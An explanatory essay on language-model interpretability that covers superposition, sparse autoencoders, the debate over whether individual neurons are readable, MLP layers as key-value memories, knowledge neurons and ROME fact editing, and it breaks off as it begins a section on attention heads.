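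Three concepts fit into two dimensions if their directions point 120 degrees apart, like the badge on a Mercedes. Call the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), and leave *b* at zero. If only A is active, *h* is (1, 0). Its dot product with A is 1, and its dot products with B and C are both −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the network rebuilds the list perfectly. If A and B are both active, *h* is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the outputs for A and B are each 0.5 instead of 1.

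| Active concepts | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With all three active, the directions cancel out and the network cannot distinguish everything from nothing.

Packing therefore works only when few concepts are active at once. If each of the three is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 1% of the inputs that activate any of them will contain a clash. If each is active half the time, more than half of those inputs will. Most things a language model might represent are rare in this sense. For example, hardly any sentences mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

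Five concepts also fit in the plane, 72 degrees apart, but when one is active, its two neighbours each give a false reading of 0.31, which the ReLU doesn't remove because it is positive. Making all the directions about 1.2 times longer and setting *b* to −0.45 corrects this, so that a single fully active concept reads 1 again and its neighbours read 0. But a concept at half strength now reads 0.28 instead of 0.5, so fitting in the extra concept causes errors even when only one concept is active.

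The number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues gave a network 20 features of decreasing importance and only five dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As they made the features rarer, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. In other runs the features formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The networks learned these arrangements during training. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

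Their networks could also compute with packed features. Computing a number's absolute value normally takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons should handle 20 numbers. When the inputs were rare enough, the 40 neurons handled more than 40. Many of these neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others, so their strongest activations seemed to represent one feature, while their weaker ones were a mixture.

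All this shows that superposition can happen, and nobody disputes the geometry behind the packing metaphor. The further claim is that large language models do the same with concepts people would recognise, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They wrote the list of features for their networks in advance, but a language model has no such list. Speaking of packed concepts suggests that there is a definite number of them, like clothes to be packed in a suitcase, and hides the possibility that there isn't.

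### The hidden dictionary

If each activation is a sum of a few items from a long list, a researcher might be able to work backwards from many activations to the list. Mathematicians had studied this kind of problem for years under the name dictionary learning. In interpretability, the usual tool for it is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which works in two steps:

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

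*x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

The first step turns the activation *x* into *f*, a much longer list of item strengths. The second step multiplies each item's direction by its strength and adds the results to get *x̂*, an approximate copy of *x*.

To train an SAE, researchers run a large amount of text through the language model, save the activations from one layer, and adjust the SAE to make two things small:

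loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many items, with λ chosen by the researcher to set the balance. A common alternative keeps the *k* strongest items and sets the others to zero. With a list 64 times as long as the activation and *k* = 32, an SAE turns 4,096 numbers into 262,144 item strengths, of which at most 32 are above zero. Training makes no reference to meaning, so a person or another language model names each item afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common.

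In 2023, Anthropic researchers split 512 neurons in a single-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, according to *Decomposing language models into understandable components*. Separate features represented DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The median neuron scored 0 on a 14-point scale of how well a person could explain it.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and extracted millions of features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. A reader's summary in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* notes that features with related meanings lay close together, so the bridge feature was near those for San Francisco and California. For about two years after the first of these studies, many researchers treated SAE features as the natural units of a language model.

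### Trouble with the numbers

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. For example, an ordinary linear probe detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than classifiers built from SAE items did. The team cut back its work on SAEs. The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe, unlike an SAE, learns from labelled examples. SAEs might still help with concepts that nobody has thought to label. But if an SAE had recovered the model's own list of concepts, a classifier should have been able to find harmful intent in that list.

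SAEs also find plausible features in networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of the Pythia language models with random numbers of a similar size and trained SAEs on the results. To score an SAE, they had a language model write an explanation of each of 100 items. They then highlighted words in several passages, some where the item was active and some where it wasn't, and asked the language model to use the explanation to tell which highlights were right. In the larger Pythia models, items from the random networks scored about as well as items from the trained ones. The score fell almost to chance when they fed a model fresh noise in place of each word, so the test does not score every SAE highly.

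The average score for explanations seems to partly reflect the text itself. Text already uses only a few words at a time from a long list, and a random network preserves much of that structure. Heap and colleagues counted how many different words activated each item the SAEs learned. In the random networks, items tended to respond to one word or a handful, at every layer. In the trained networks, items in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as more abstract features would. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score can't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

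SAEs also copy a model's activations imperfectly. In a 2024 post in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq wrote that when the SAE's version replaces the activations at one layer, the model usually predicts text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq argued that most papers hid this by reporting the increase in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing loss takes more computing power late in training. Neel Nanda broadly agreed in a reply, but said that converting loss into computing power is difficult and guessed that SAEs could be useful even though they make bad copies.

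The dictionary metaphor is also weaker when an SAE reconstructs activations poorly, because whatever the SAE leaves out has no entry. One response was to stay closer to the model's own parts. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) argues that SAEs often do poorly in causal tests and that their training isn't explicitly tied to the model's computations, so it factorises the activations of MLP neurons directly. Other researchers asked whether the neurons had needed translating at all.

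### Back to the neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs put neurons at a disadvantage. Those comparisons used the summed output of the MLP layer, whose axes are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream, instead of the activations of the neurons themselves.

They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like…". Let *m* be how much more strongly the model favours the right form of the verb than the wrong one. The researchers pick a set of neurons, the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. The circuit's faithfulness is then

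(*m* with only the circuit working − *m* with nothing working) / (*m* for the whole model − *m* with nothing working)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. A reverse test averaged out the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. Averaging out a good circuit should bring the score close to 0.

Switching from the layer's output to its neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. This is good evidence that the model doesn't spread a grammatical distinction across all its neurons. But agreement is a simple task, and a neuron that matters to it can also do something unrelated in other tasks. A small circuit can also be hard to interpret. For a question about the capital of the state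 containing Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons, from which the researchers selected by hand 23 with meaningful descriptions.

The dispute intensified in October 2026, when Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, withdrew the car-and-dog example that *Zoom In* had made famous. If the network had stored the car concept among the dog neurons, some later neuron should have combined those neurons in the right proportions to recover it. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now reports that no later neuron does this, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

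Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design but the same size and training data. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were interpretable too, though the smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. This is a more serious problem for superposition than the loss of one example, because the theory predicts that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated things, and these networks combined related things instead.

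For language models, Cammarata gives an estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. About 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The word "pole" needs explaining. In most current models, a neuron's activation is a product of two terms:

*n* = *g*(*x* · *w*_gate) × (*x* · *w*_up)

The second term can be positive or negative, so a neuron can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. Cammarata counts the two signs separately, so a neuron with one role when positive and an unrelated role when negative counts as two clean poles. Older studies might have called the same neuron polysemantic.

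Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate also depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron first detected the letters "iy" during training, then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might list two unrelated jobs, while someone who had watched it develop would see one job with offshoots. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but the two figures come from different measurements, so they don't show a rise from 1.7% to 90%.

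### How much do weak activations matter?

A few weeks later, Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire reported firmer numbers in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP layer into many small networks, called experts, and uses a router to send each token to only a few of them. When they kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

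In the toy networks, neurons had clean strong activations and mixed weak ones. Researchers had seen the same pattern in real language models, and Elhage and colleagues counted the match as evidence for superposition. If the weak activations carried packed features that the model needed, discarding them should do a lot of damage. Loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that most of them carry little. But Bushnaq's warning about linear scales applies here too, because even a small rise in a good model's loss may represent a lot of training.

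Tigges and colleagues then looked at what the neurons do, by tracing which earlier neurons drive each one and which later ones use it. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest. Some were genuinely polysemantic. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions:

- A language model given the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
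- When the researchers switched a neuron off and put in activations guessed from its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could have undone.
- Agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Even a vague description such as "American geography" would pass a comparison with random text. The repair test is harder to pass by luck because the guesses have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use, but it covers only the neurons' strong activations.

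In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 23, 2026), work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas older studies had looked at what makes it active. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, although its activations alone make it look like a textbook case of polysemanticity.

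They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not rule out a neuron contributing one concept in one text and a different concept in another. They also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a researcher does not need a new translation at every layer.

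### Replies from the critics

Five days later, inneratom-ai replied to Cammarata with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), which repeated the Goodfire test on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they need still rises.

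| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The reply also qualifies the 7.8% figure, because the Goodfire test left alone one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, but needs only 12% if they are all ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. They looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the same tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the Goodfire model.

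These counts are compatible with most neurons having a single function, but they weaken the case that such neurons would make a model easy to understand. A model could use 286,000 neurons on one token, and nobody can follow that many contributions, even if every neuron is accurately labelled.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, but not among the MLP neurons of a well-trained model that is using its full capacity. She argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and she doubts that a network would gain much by using neurons to correct the errors. She also thinks that compression is needed much more in the residual stream. Finally, she cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components. It yielded fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons,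 whereas superposition should produce more.

The sizes of the two parts support her point about compression. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all, and they all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, which is 112 neurons per dimension. Even if each neuron stood for only one concept, the neurons' output directions would have to overlap. Single-concept neurons are therefore compatible with superposition in the residual stream, and if hundreds of thousands of them each stand for a different concept, superposition there is unavoidable.

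Overlap in the residual stream also makes a model's weights harder to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that this problem would remain even if researchers had a perfect list of features. Two components whose directions overlap appear connected, and someone reading the weights might take the connection for part of the model's reasoning, even though the two are never active on the same text. Such connections do nothing useful and may do harm. Because the problem lies in the connections between units, it would arise whether the units were neurons or SAE features.

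The two sides do contradict each other about individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neurons with one clean meaning seemed rare in large language models, and Turner and colleagues still assumed in August 2026 that each neuron's activation contributes to several features. If those claims are right, Cammarata's 90% and Shone and Dunlap's 1% can't both be right too, unless the two sides mean different things by "feature", which they may well do. An SAE with a longer list of features tends to split one feature into several narrower ones, so the same car neuron would count as representing one feature on a short list and a dozen on a long one. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure, which will first have to define "feature".

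Another objection is that, even if the neurons are readable, it is unclear what they explain. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that researchers took up interpretability to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had seen yet. An explanation should therefore predict what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation better than someone could by simply reading the prompt. The post calls for tests on nonsense text, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and on attempts to trick it into misbehaving. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail all of these tests.

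Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* provides some evidence on how useful neurons are. They chose neurons by their descriptions and by what the neurons add to the output, then used them without further training to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAEs had at Google DeepMind. The neurons were better at steering the model, which they did about as well as trained methods.

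## Do MLP layers work like a memory of keys and values?

A neuron in an MLP layer looks like an entry in a memory, with its input weights as the address and its output weights as the contents. Geva, Schuster and colleagues called the input weights a key and the output weights a value in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), and studied what the entries contain. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, so if the comparison is right, most of a language model's weights serve as memory.

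### A lookup that returns a mixture

Leaving out some small constants, an MLP layer computes

FF(*x*) = *f*(*x K*ᵀ) *V*

Here *x* is the vector at one token position, each row of *K* is one neuron's key, and each row of *V* is one neuron's value. The product *x K*ᵀ gives each neuron a score, and the function *f* (for example, a ReLU) turns the scores into activations. Multiplying by *V* then adds up the values, each weighted by its neuron's activation.

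In 2015, Sukhbaatar and colleagues had described a network component designed as a memory. It computes

MN(*x*) = softmax(*x K*ᵀ) *V*

The two equations differ only in the function in the middle, and Geva and colleagues based their comparison on this. (These keys are weights, unlike the "keys" of an attention head, which the model computes from the text.)

The activation function matters more than it seems to. Take a layer with two neurons, whose keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1) and whose values are (0, 1) and (1, 0). For the input (1, 1), the scores are 1 and 2. The ReLU leaves both unchanged, so the layer outputs a mix of the two values, 1 × (0, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 1), instead of retrieving one of them.

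| Input | Scores | MLP layer (ReLU) | Neural memory (softmax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, 2 | (2, 1) | (0.73, 0.27) |
| (2, 2) | 2, 4 | (4, 2) | (0.88, 0.12) |
| (10, 10) | 10, 20 | (20, 10) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| (−1, −1) | −1, −2 | (0, 0) | (0.27, 0.73) |

Softmax makes each key's weight depend on the scores of all the keys. As the scores grow, the best match takes nearly all the weight, and the softmax memory comes close to returning a single record, in this case (1, 0). An MLP layer computes each neuron's activation separately, so the mixture stays at two parts to one however large the scores become. The MLP layer can also return nothing, as in the last row, whereas the softmax memory always returns something.

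The metaphor is therefore literal only in that each neuron compares the input with a fixed list of numbers and adds another fixed list in proportion to the match. The equation doesn't require the keys to match anything a person would recognise, or the values to hold facts.

The comparison fits most current models even less well, because a neuron's activation in them is a product of two terms and can be negative. Such a neuron has two keys, and it sometimes subtracts its value instead of adding it, which an ordinary memory never does. The neuron that contributes "John" for both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel works this way. Shone and Dunlap note that its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it contributes the reverse of its output weights.

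### What the keys match and the values predict

Geva and colleagues tested the added claim on a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They picked ten neurons at random from every layer, 160 in total, and searched the training text for the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25.

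The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly about wording, such as one neuron whose examples all ended in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, the patterns were more often about a subject, such as television shows.

Three out of 25 is a low threshold, though random sentences would seldom meet it. A neuron with three or four patterns is also an unusual memory record, because it has several addresses. The paper prints the full set of examples for only one neuron, which responded mainly to text ending in "press", including both players pressing buttons and companies getting bad press.

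To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the matrix that normally turns the model's final vector into scores for the next token. This ranked about 270,000 tokens for each neuron. They then checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that came next in the text that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, but the match rate began to rise at layer 11 and reached 3.5%.

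Guessing at random would succeed 0.0004% of the time, so the values in the upper layers clearly carry information about what follows. But for more than 96% of the neurons, the value's top-ranked token was not the next one. The test is strict, since it compares one token with one example and many words can sensibly follow a phrase. Geva and colleagues also checked the 100 values with the most confident predictions against each neuron's 50 strongest examples, and for 46 of them the predicted token came next in at least one example. In the best published case, the top-ranked token was "part", which came next in 92% of the neuron's examples, such as "owing in large part". The poor results in the lower layers may also be partly due to the method, which treats every layer's output as if it went straight into the final scores.

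Geva and colleagues found the strongest evidence against a simple lookup by examining whole layers. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000 records at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was often a common word such as "the" or "of", or the text so far was very short. They suggest that the model may store very common patterns in individual neurons and build the rest by combining many neurons.

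Adding a layer's output to the residual stream could also produce a prediction that was the top choice of neither. The stream's existing prediction usually survived. When it changed, it rarely became the layer's own top prediction, and more often became a third token. In a hand-checked sample of 100 changes in the last layer, two-thirds were to an unrelated word, for example from "people" to "same". "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" conjectures that the layer sometimes works as a veto, lowering the top candidate's score so that another token becomes the prediction.

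### From patterns to facts

For a program that predicts the next token, "Canada's capital is Ottawa" is a pattern much like "owing in large part". The idea that MLP layers store patterns therefore led easily to the idea that they store facts, which two groups had proposed by 2022. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe and test both proposals in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*

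Dai and colleagues coined the term "knowledge neuron". They claimed that a fact such as Canada's capital sits in two to five neurons, usually near the top of the model. To find them, they gave each neuron a score. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is *a*, and let *w* be its real activation on that prompt. The score is

*w* ∫₀¹ *P*′(γ*w*) dγ = *P*(*w*) − *P*(0)

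The left-hand side adds up the effect on the answer's probability as the neuron's activation rises gradually from zero. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this equals the drop in probability from switching the neuron off. The score therefore shows how much the neuron matters to the answer, but not why.

The number of neurons found per fact also depends on how the search works. Following Dai's method, Niu and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly on at least 70% of the prompts for a fact, then raised or lowered that percentage until two to five neurons were left. Such a search will return a handful of neurons per fact whether or not the model concentrates facts in so few neurons.

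Meng and colleagues used a different method, which they called causal tracing. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and added random noise to the tokens for the subject, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored one internal state at a time to its original value and recorded which restorations brought the answer back. Restoration worked best in the MLP layers in the middle of the model and in the attention layers near the top. They concluded that a middle MLP layer retrieves the fact and that attention then copies it to the position where the model produces its answer.

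They used this account to build Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that rewrites a fact by changing one MLP layer's weights. ROME applies the memory metaphor differently than Geva and colleagues did. A key is the whole list of activations that the layer computes for the fact's subject, and a value is the layer's whole output, so a single record involves every active neuron. This idea comes from the older theory of associative memory, in which one matrix stores many pairs of patterns on top of one another.

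In its simplest form, such an edit is easy to write down. If *m* is the list of activations for the subject and *y* is the output that would make the model give the new answer, the new matrix is

*V*′ = *V* + *m*ᵀ(*y* − *mV*) / (*m* · *m*)

In the two-neuron example, the input (1, 1) gave the activations (1, 2) and the output (2, 1). Suppose an editor wants the output to be (0, 3) instead. The formula changes the first neuron's value from (0, 1) to (−0.4, 1.4) and the second's from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.8), so the layer now returns 1 × (−0.4, 1.4) + 2 × (0.2, 0.8) = (0, 3). The edit alters both neurons to change one output, and it also changes an output the editor didn't intend to change. The input (0, 1) activates only the second neuron, so its output moves from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.8).

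The spillover follows a rule. For any other list of activations *m*′, the output changes by

(*m*′ · *m*) / (*m* · *m*) × (*y* − *mV*)

An edit affects other inputs to the extent that their activations overlap with those of the edited subject. ROME adds a correction to protect a layer's common inputs, which changes how it measures the overlap, but the effect still depends on overlap. To change a fact and not just a sentence, an edit should affect every way of expressing the fact and nothing else. However, the activations for some of those expressions may not overlap with the edited subject's, while those for unrelated inputs may.

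### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Changing a fact by editing a layer does not prove that the layer held the fact. In 2023, Hase and colleagues compared the results of causal tracing with the effects of ROME edits and found that where tracing located a fact poorly predicted where an edit would work.

The transformer's design makes this less surprising. Every layer adds to the same running total, so an edit to one layer can outweigh what the others contribute, even if that layer had little to do with the original answer. Causal tracing is also ambiguous. Restoring a state shows that information about the Space Needle passes through that point, but an earlier layer may have supplied it.

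Hase and colleagues concluded that understanding a mechanism may not always help change a model's behaviour. Niu and colleagues accept their results but reject this conclusion. They argue that the methods are too narrow, because they trace several stages of recall but edit only the MLP weights, and they expect a fuller account of the mechanism to help.

Niu and colleagues also tested whether knowledge neurons are specific to facts. They ran Dai's search on grammar, using pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, the search picked out one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. It found the plural neuron in every pair with "these" or "those". Switching that neuron off lowered the probability of plural words that weren't used in the search, such as "both" and "several".

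Grammar was about as concentrated as facts, and in the same upper layers. Causal tracing also worked on grammar, but the two separate places that Meng and colleagues reported could not be told apart, and the same was true for many facts. A simpler reading of these results is that both methods find whatever affects the next word, and that the neurons were called "knowledge neurons" because the researchers chose prompts about facts. The results could also mean that the memory holds grammar along with facts.

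The plural neuron didn't quite match the rules of grammar either. Switching it off also made "scattered" less likely. English allows "scattered rioting", but the word mostly comes before plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together. Switching off the neurons that the search found reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. In an earlier evaluation by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues, editing knowledge neurons for facts produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

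ROME is far more reliable on the exact statement it edits, with success rates between 96% and 100% in the tests that Niu and colleagues ran on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. It did much worse when they replaced a word with a synonym or turned the statement around. These are some of the sentences that GPT-2 XL produced after an edit:

| Edit | Sentences from the edited model |
|---|---|
| The capital of Canada: Ottawa becomes Rome | "The capital of Canada is Rome." |
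| | "Ottawa is the capital of Canada's federalist system of government." |
| | "Rome is the capital of Italy." |
| Whom to see for a toothache: a dentist becomes a lawyer | "To treat my toothache, I should see a lawyer." |
| | "To treat my tooth pain, I should see a dentist." |

The sentence about Italy is weak evidence, because nobody edited Italy, and Rome could be the capital of both countries. The other failures are what we would expect from the overlap rule. ROME ties the new answer to the activations for the edited subject. "Tooth pain" is a different subject with different activations, so the edit mostly doesn't affect it. A sentence that starts with "Ottawa" contains no "Canada" to trigger the edit. A clerk with a card for each country could look up the right card by country or by capital, but an MLP layer works only from key to value and has to learn the reverse association separately.

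Editing one fact in a model should also change the facts that depend on it. Yunzhi Yao and colleagues tested this by changing where the software engineer Watts Humphrey studied from Trinity College to Harvard, then asking in which city he went to university. The answer should change from Dublin to Boston. Edited models answered about 90% of simple paraphrases correctly, but only about 50% of questions about consequences like this one. Some of the gap may arise because models are bad at two-step questions, even about facts they learned in ordinary training. Still, an edit that fails on half of these questions has changed how the model completes certain sentences more than it has changed what the model could be said to know.

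Niu and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and no knowledge at all. The edits show that writing a new association into one layer changes little, but training may have stored the original fact differently, by adjusting many layers together over thousands of examples. If the model holds a fact in several places, changing only one of them would fail in just these ways.

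### Readable neurons, scattered facts

Interest in keys and values revived when researchers began to doubt sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE has the same two-step form as an MLP layer, so the layer is already a kind of dictionary, which the model learned during its own training. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues therefore ran the same tests on neurons and SAE features in five language models in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

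In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, automatic explanations scored 0.71 for neurons and 0.78 for SAE features. A network with random weights scored 0.68, so neither result means much by itself. One of the researchers then read the top ten texts for 50 neurons and 50 SAE features without knowing which were which, and found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons and 35 of the SAE features. The neurons were "nearly as interpretable" as the SAE features, but most of both had no clear pattern in this test. Geva's students had found a pattern for every neuron they looked at, but they studied a different model and used a much more lenient rule.

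Two other results from Ye and colleagues bear more directly on memory. When they kept only the ten most active of the layer's 9,216 neurons for each token, those neurons accounted for 16% of the variation in the layer's output, so the best few matches are a small part of what the layer returns. They also tried to change one attribute of a thing, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. Edits to neurons changed the intended attribute about 1% of the time, and edits to SAE features did so even less often. The other attributes stayed the same in about 95% of cases or more, but this is to be expected when the edits have so little effect.

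Ye and colleagues also compared the neurons with a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate an MLP layer with few units active at a time. The transcoder's features were at least as readable as the neurons, but only 527 of the 9,216 neurons closely matched one of those features. Two descriptions of the same layer can therefore both be readable and barely overlap. The neurons have the advantage of being part of the model's own computation.

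In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Researchers had long complained that facts seem to spread over many neurons, which would make them impossible to read off. But Shone and Dunlap also found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and they describe recall as following several paths that a person can interpret. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that for 15 of the 18 facts they tested, they had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to eliminate the fact. The probability of the right answer fell gradually as they removed more neurons.

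That is far more than Dai's two to five neurons, though still a tiny share of those in a model like Llama 3.1 8B. We would also expect a gradual decline if a fact is a sum of many contributions, whereas deleting a database record removes the fact all at once.

One of the facts was who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. After Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons that helped the model recall Gabriel García Márquez, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another celebrated Latin American writer. The remaining contributions still favored someone of that description. Shone and Dunlap suggest that models may make some false statements this way, giving a plausible answer when the correct one is missing, although a single example can't show how common this is. "Related to the fact" is also a loose standard, since it would include neurons for Latin America or for novelists, which would help with thousands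 of other questions.

This kind of reuse is a serious problem for the idea that facts are stored in separate records. The "John" neuron contributes to both a fact about software and a fact about the Bible, so removing it would weaken both. This complicates attempts to make a model forget something, because deletion is simple only when each record belongs to one fact.

### Recall without a single lookup

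Talk of memory also suggests that a layer can return only what training put there. The same equation can do arithmetic. The pair of neurons that computes an absolute value, for instance, has the keys 1 and −1, and both values are 1:

ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) = |*x*|

This works for any number, including numbers that never appeared in training, so describing these two neurons as a memory with two records would miss what they do. The equation is the general form of a two-layer network, which can approximate almost any smooth function if it has enough neurons. Geva's experiments show that many neurons in one model respond to recognisable patterns, but not that MLP layers only look things up. The mixtures and vetoes that the experiments found in the same model look more like calculation.

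A model can take more than one pass through its layers to recall even a plain fact. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) reports on a study by researchers at Google Research and the Technion. They estimate that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% of the facts tested but fail to recall a third without extra reasoning. Reasoning at length recovered up to 65% of the facts that models could not recall directly. The researchers describe this as a gap between storage and retrieval, which applies the memory metaphor to a whole model. OpenAI has not released GPT-5's weights, so outsiders can only infer from its answers that a fact is "encoded", and the result doesn't show which layers hold it. It does show that failing to produce a fact is poor evidence that the model lacks it. When a model writes out some reasoning first, its MLP layers have new text to respond to, so different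 keys may match.

Each MLP layer processes one position at a time, so it depends on attention for information from the rest of the text. The title *One Hundred Years of Solitude* spans several tokens, none of which identifies the book by itself, so attention has to combine them before a key for the novel can match. If the model has to produce the answer several words later, attention also has to carry the result to that position. Meng and colleagues assigned attention this second role in their account of recall, but they edited only the MLP layer.

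## Does attention route information?

The word "attention" suggests a person concentrating on part of a scene, which implies that a word with a high attention weight is important to the model. Interpretability researchers more often compare attention to routing, in which a head carries information from one position in the text to another. The two comparisons lead to different predictions, and the equations for attention fit routing much better.

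### Where to read and what to copy

Written out in full, as in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), a head computes two things for the token at position *i*:

*a*ᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( (*x*ᵢ *W*_Q) · (*x*ⱼ *W*_K) / √*d* )

output at *i* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ · (*x*ⱼ *W*_V *W*_O)

The first line gives the attention weights. Before the softmax, it divides each score by the square root of *d*, the length of the query and key vectors. In the second line, *W*_V turns each token's residual stream into a short "value" vector, and *W*_O converts it back to the size of the stream.

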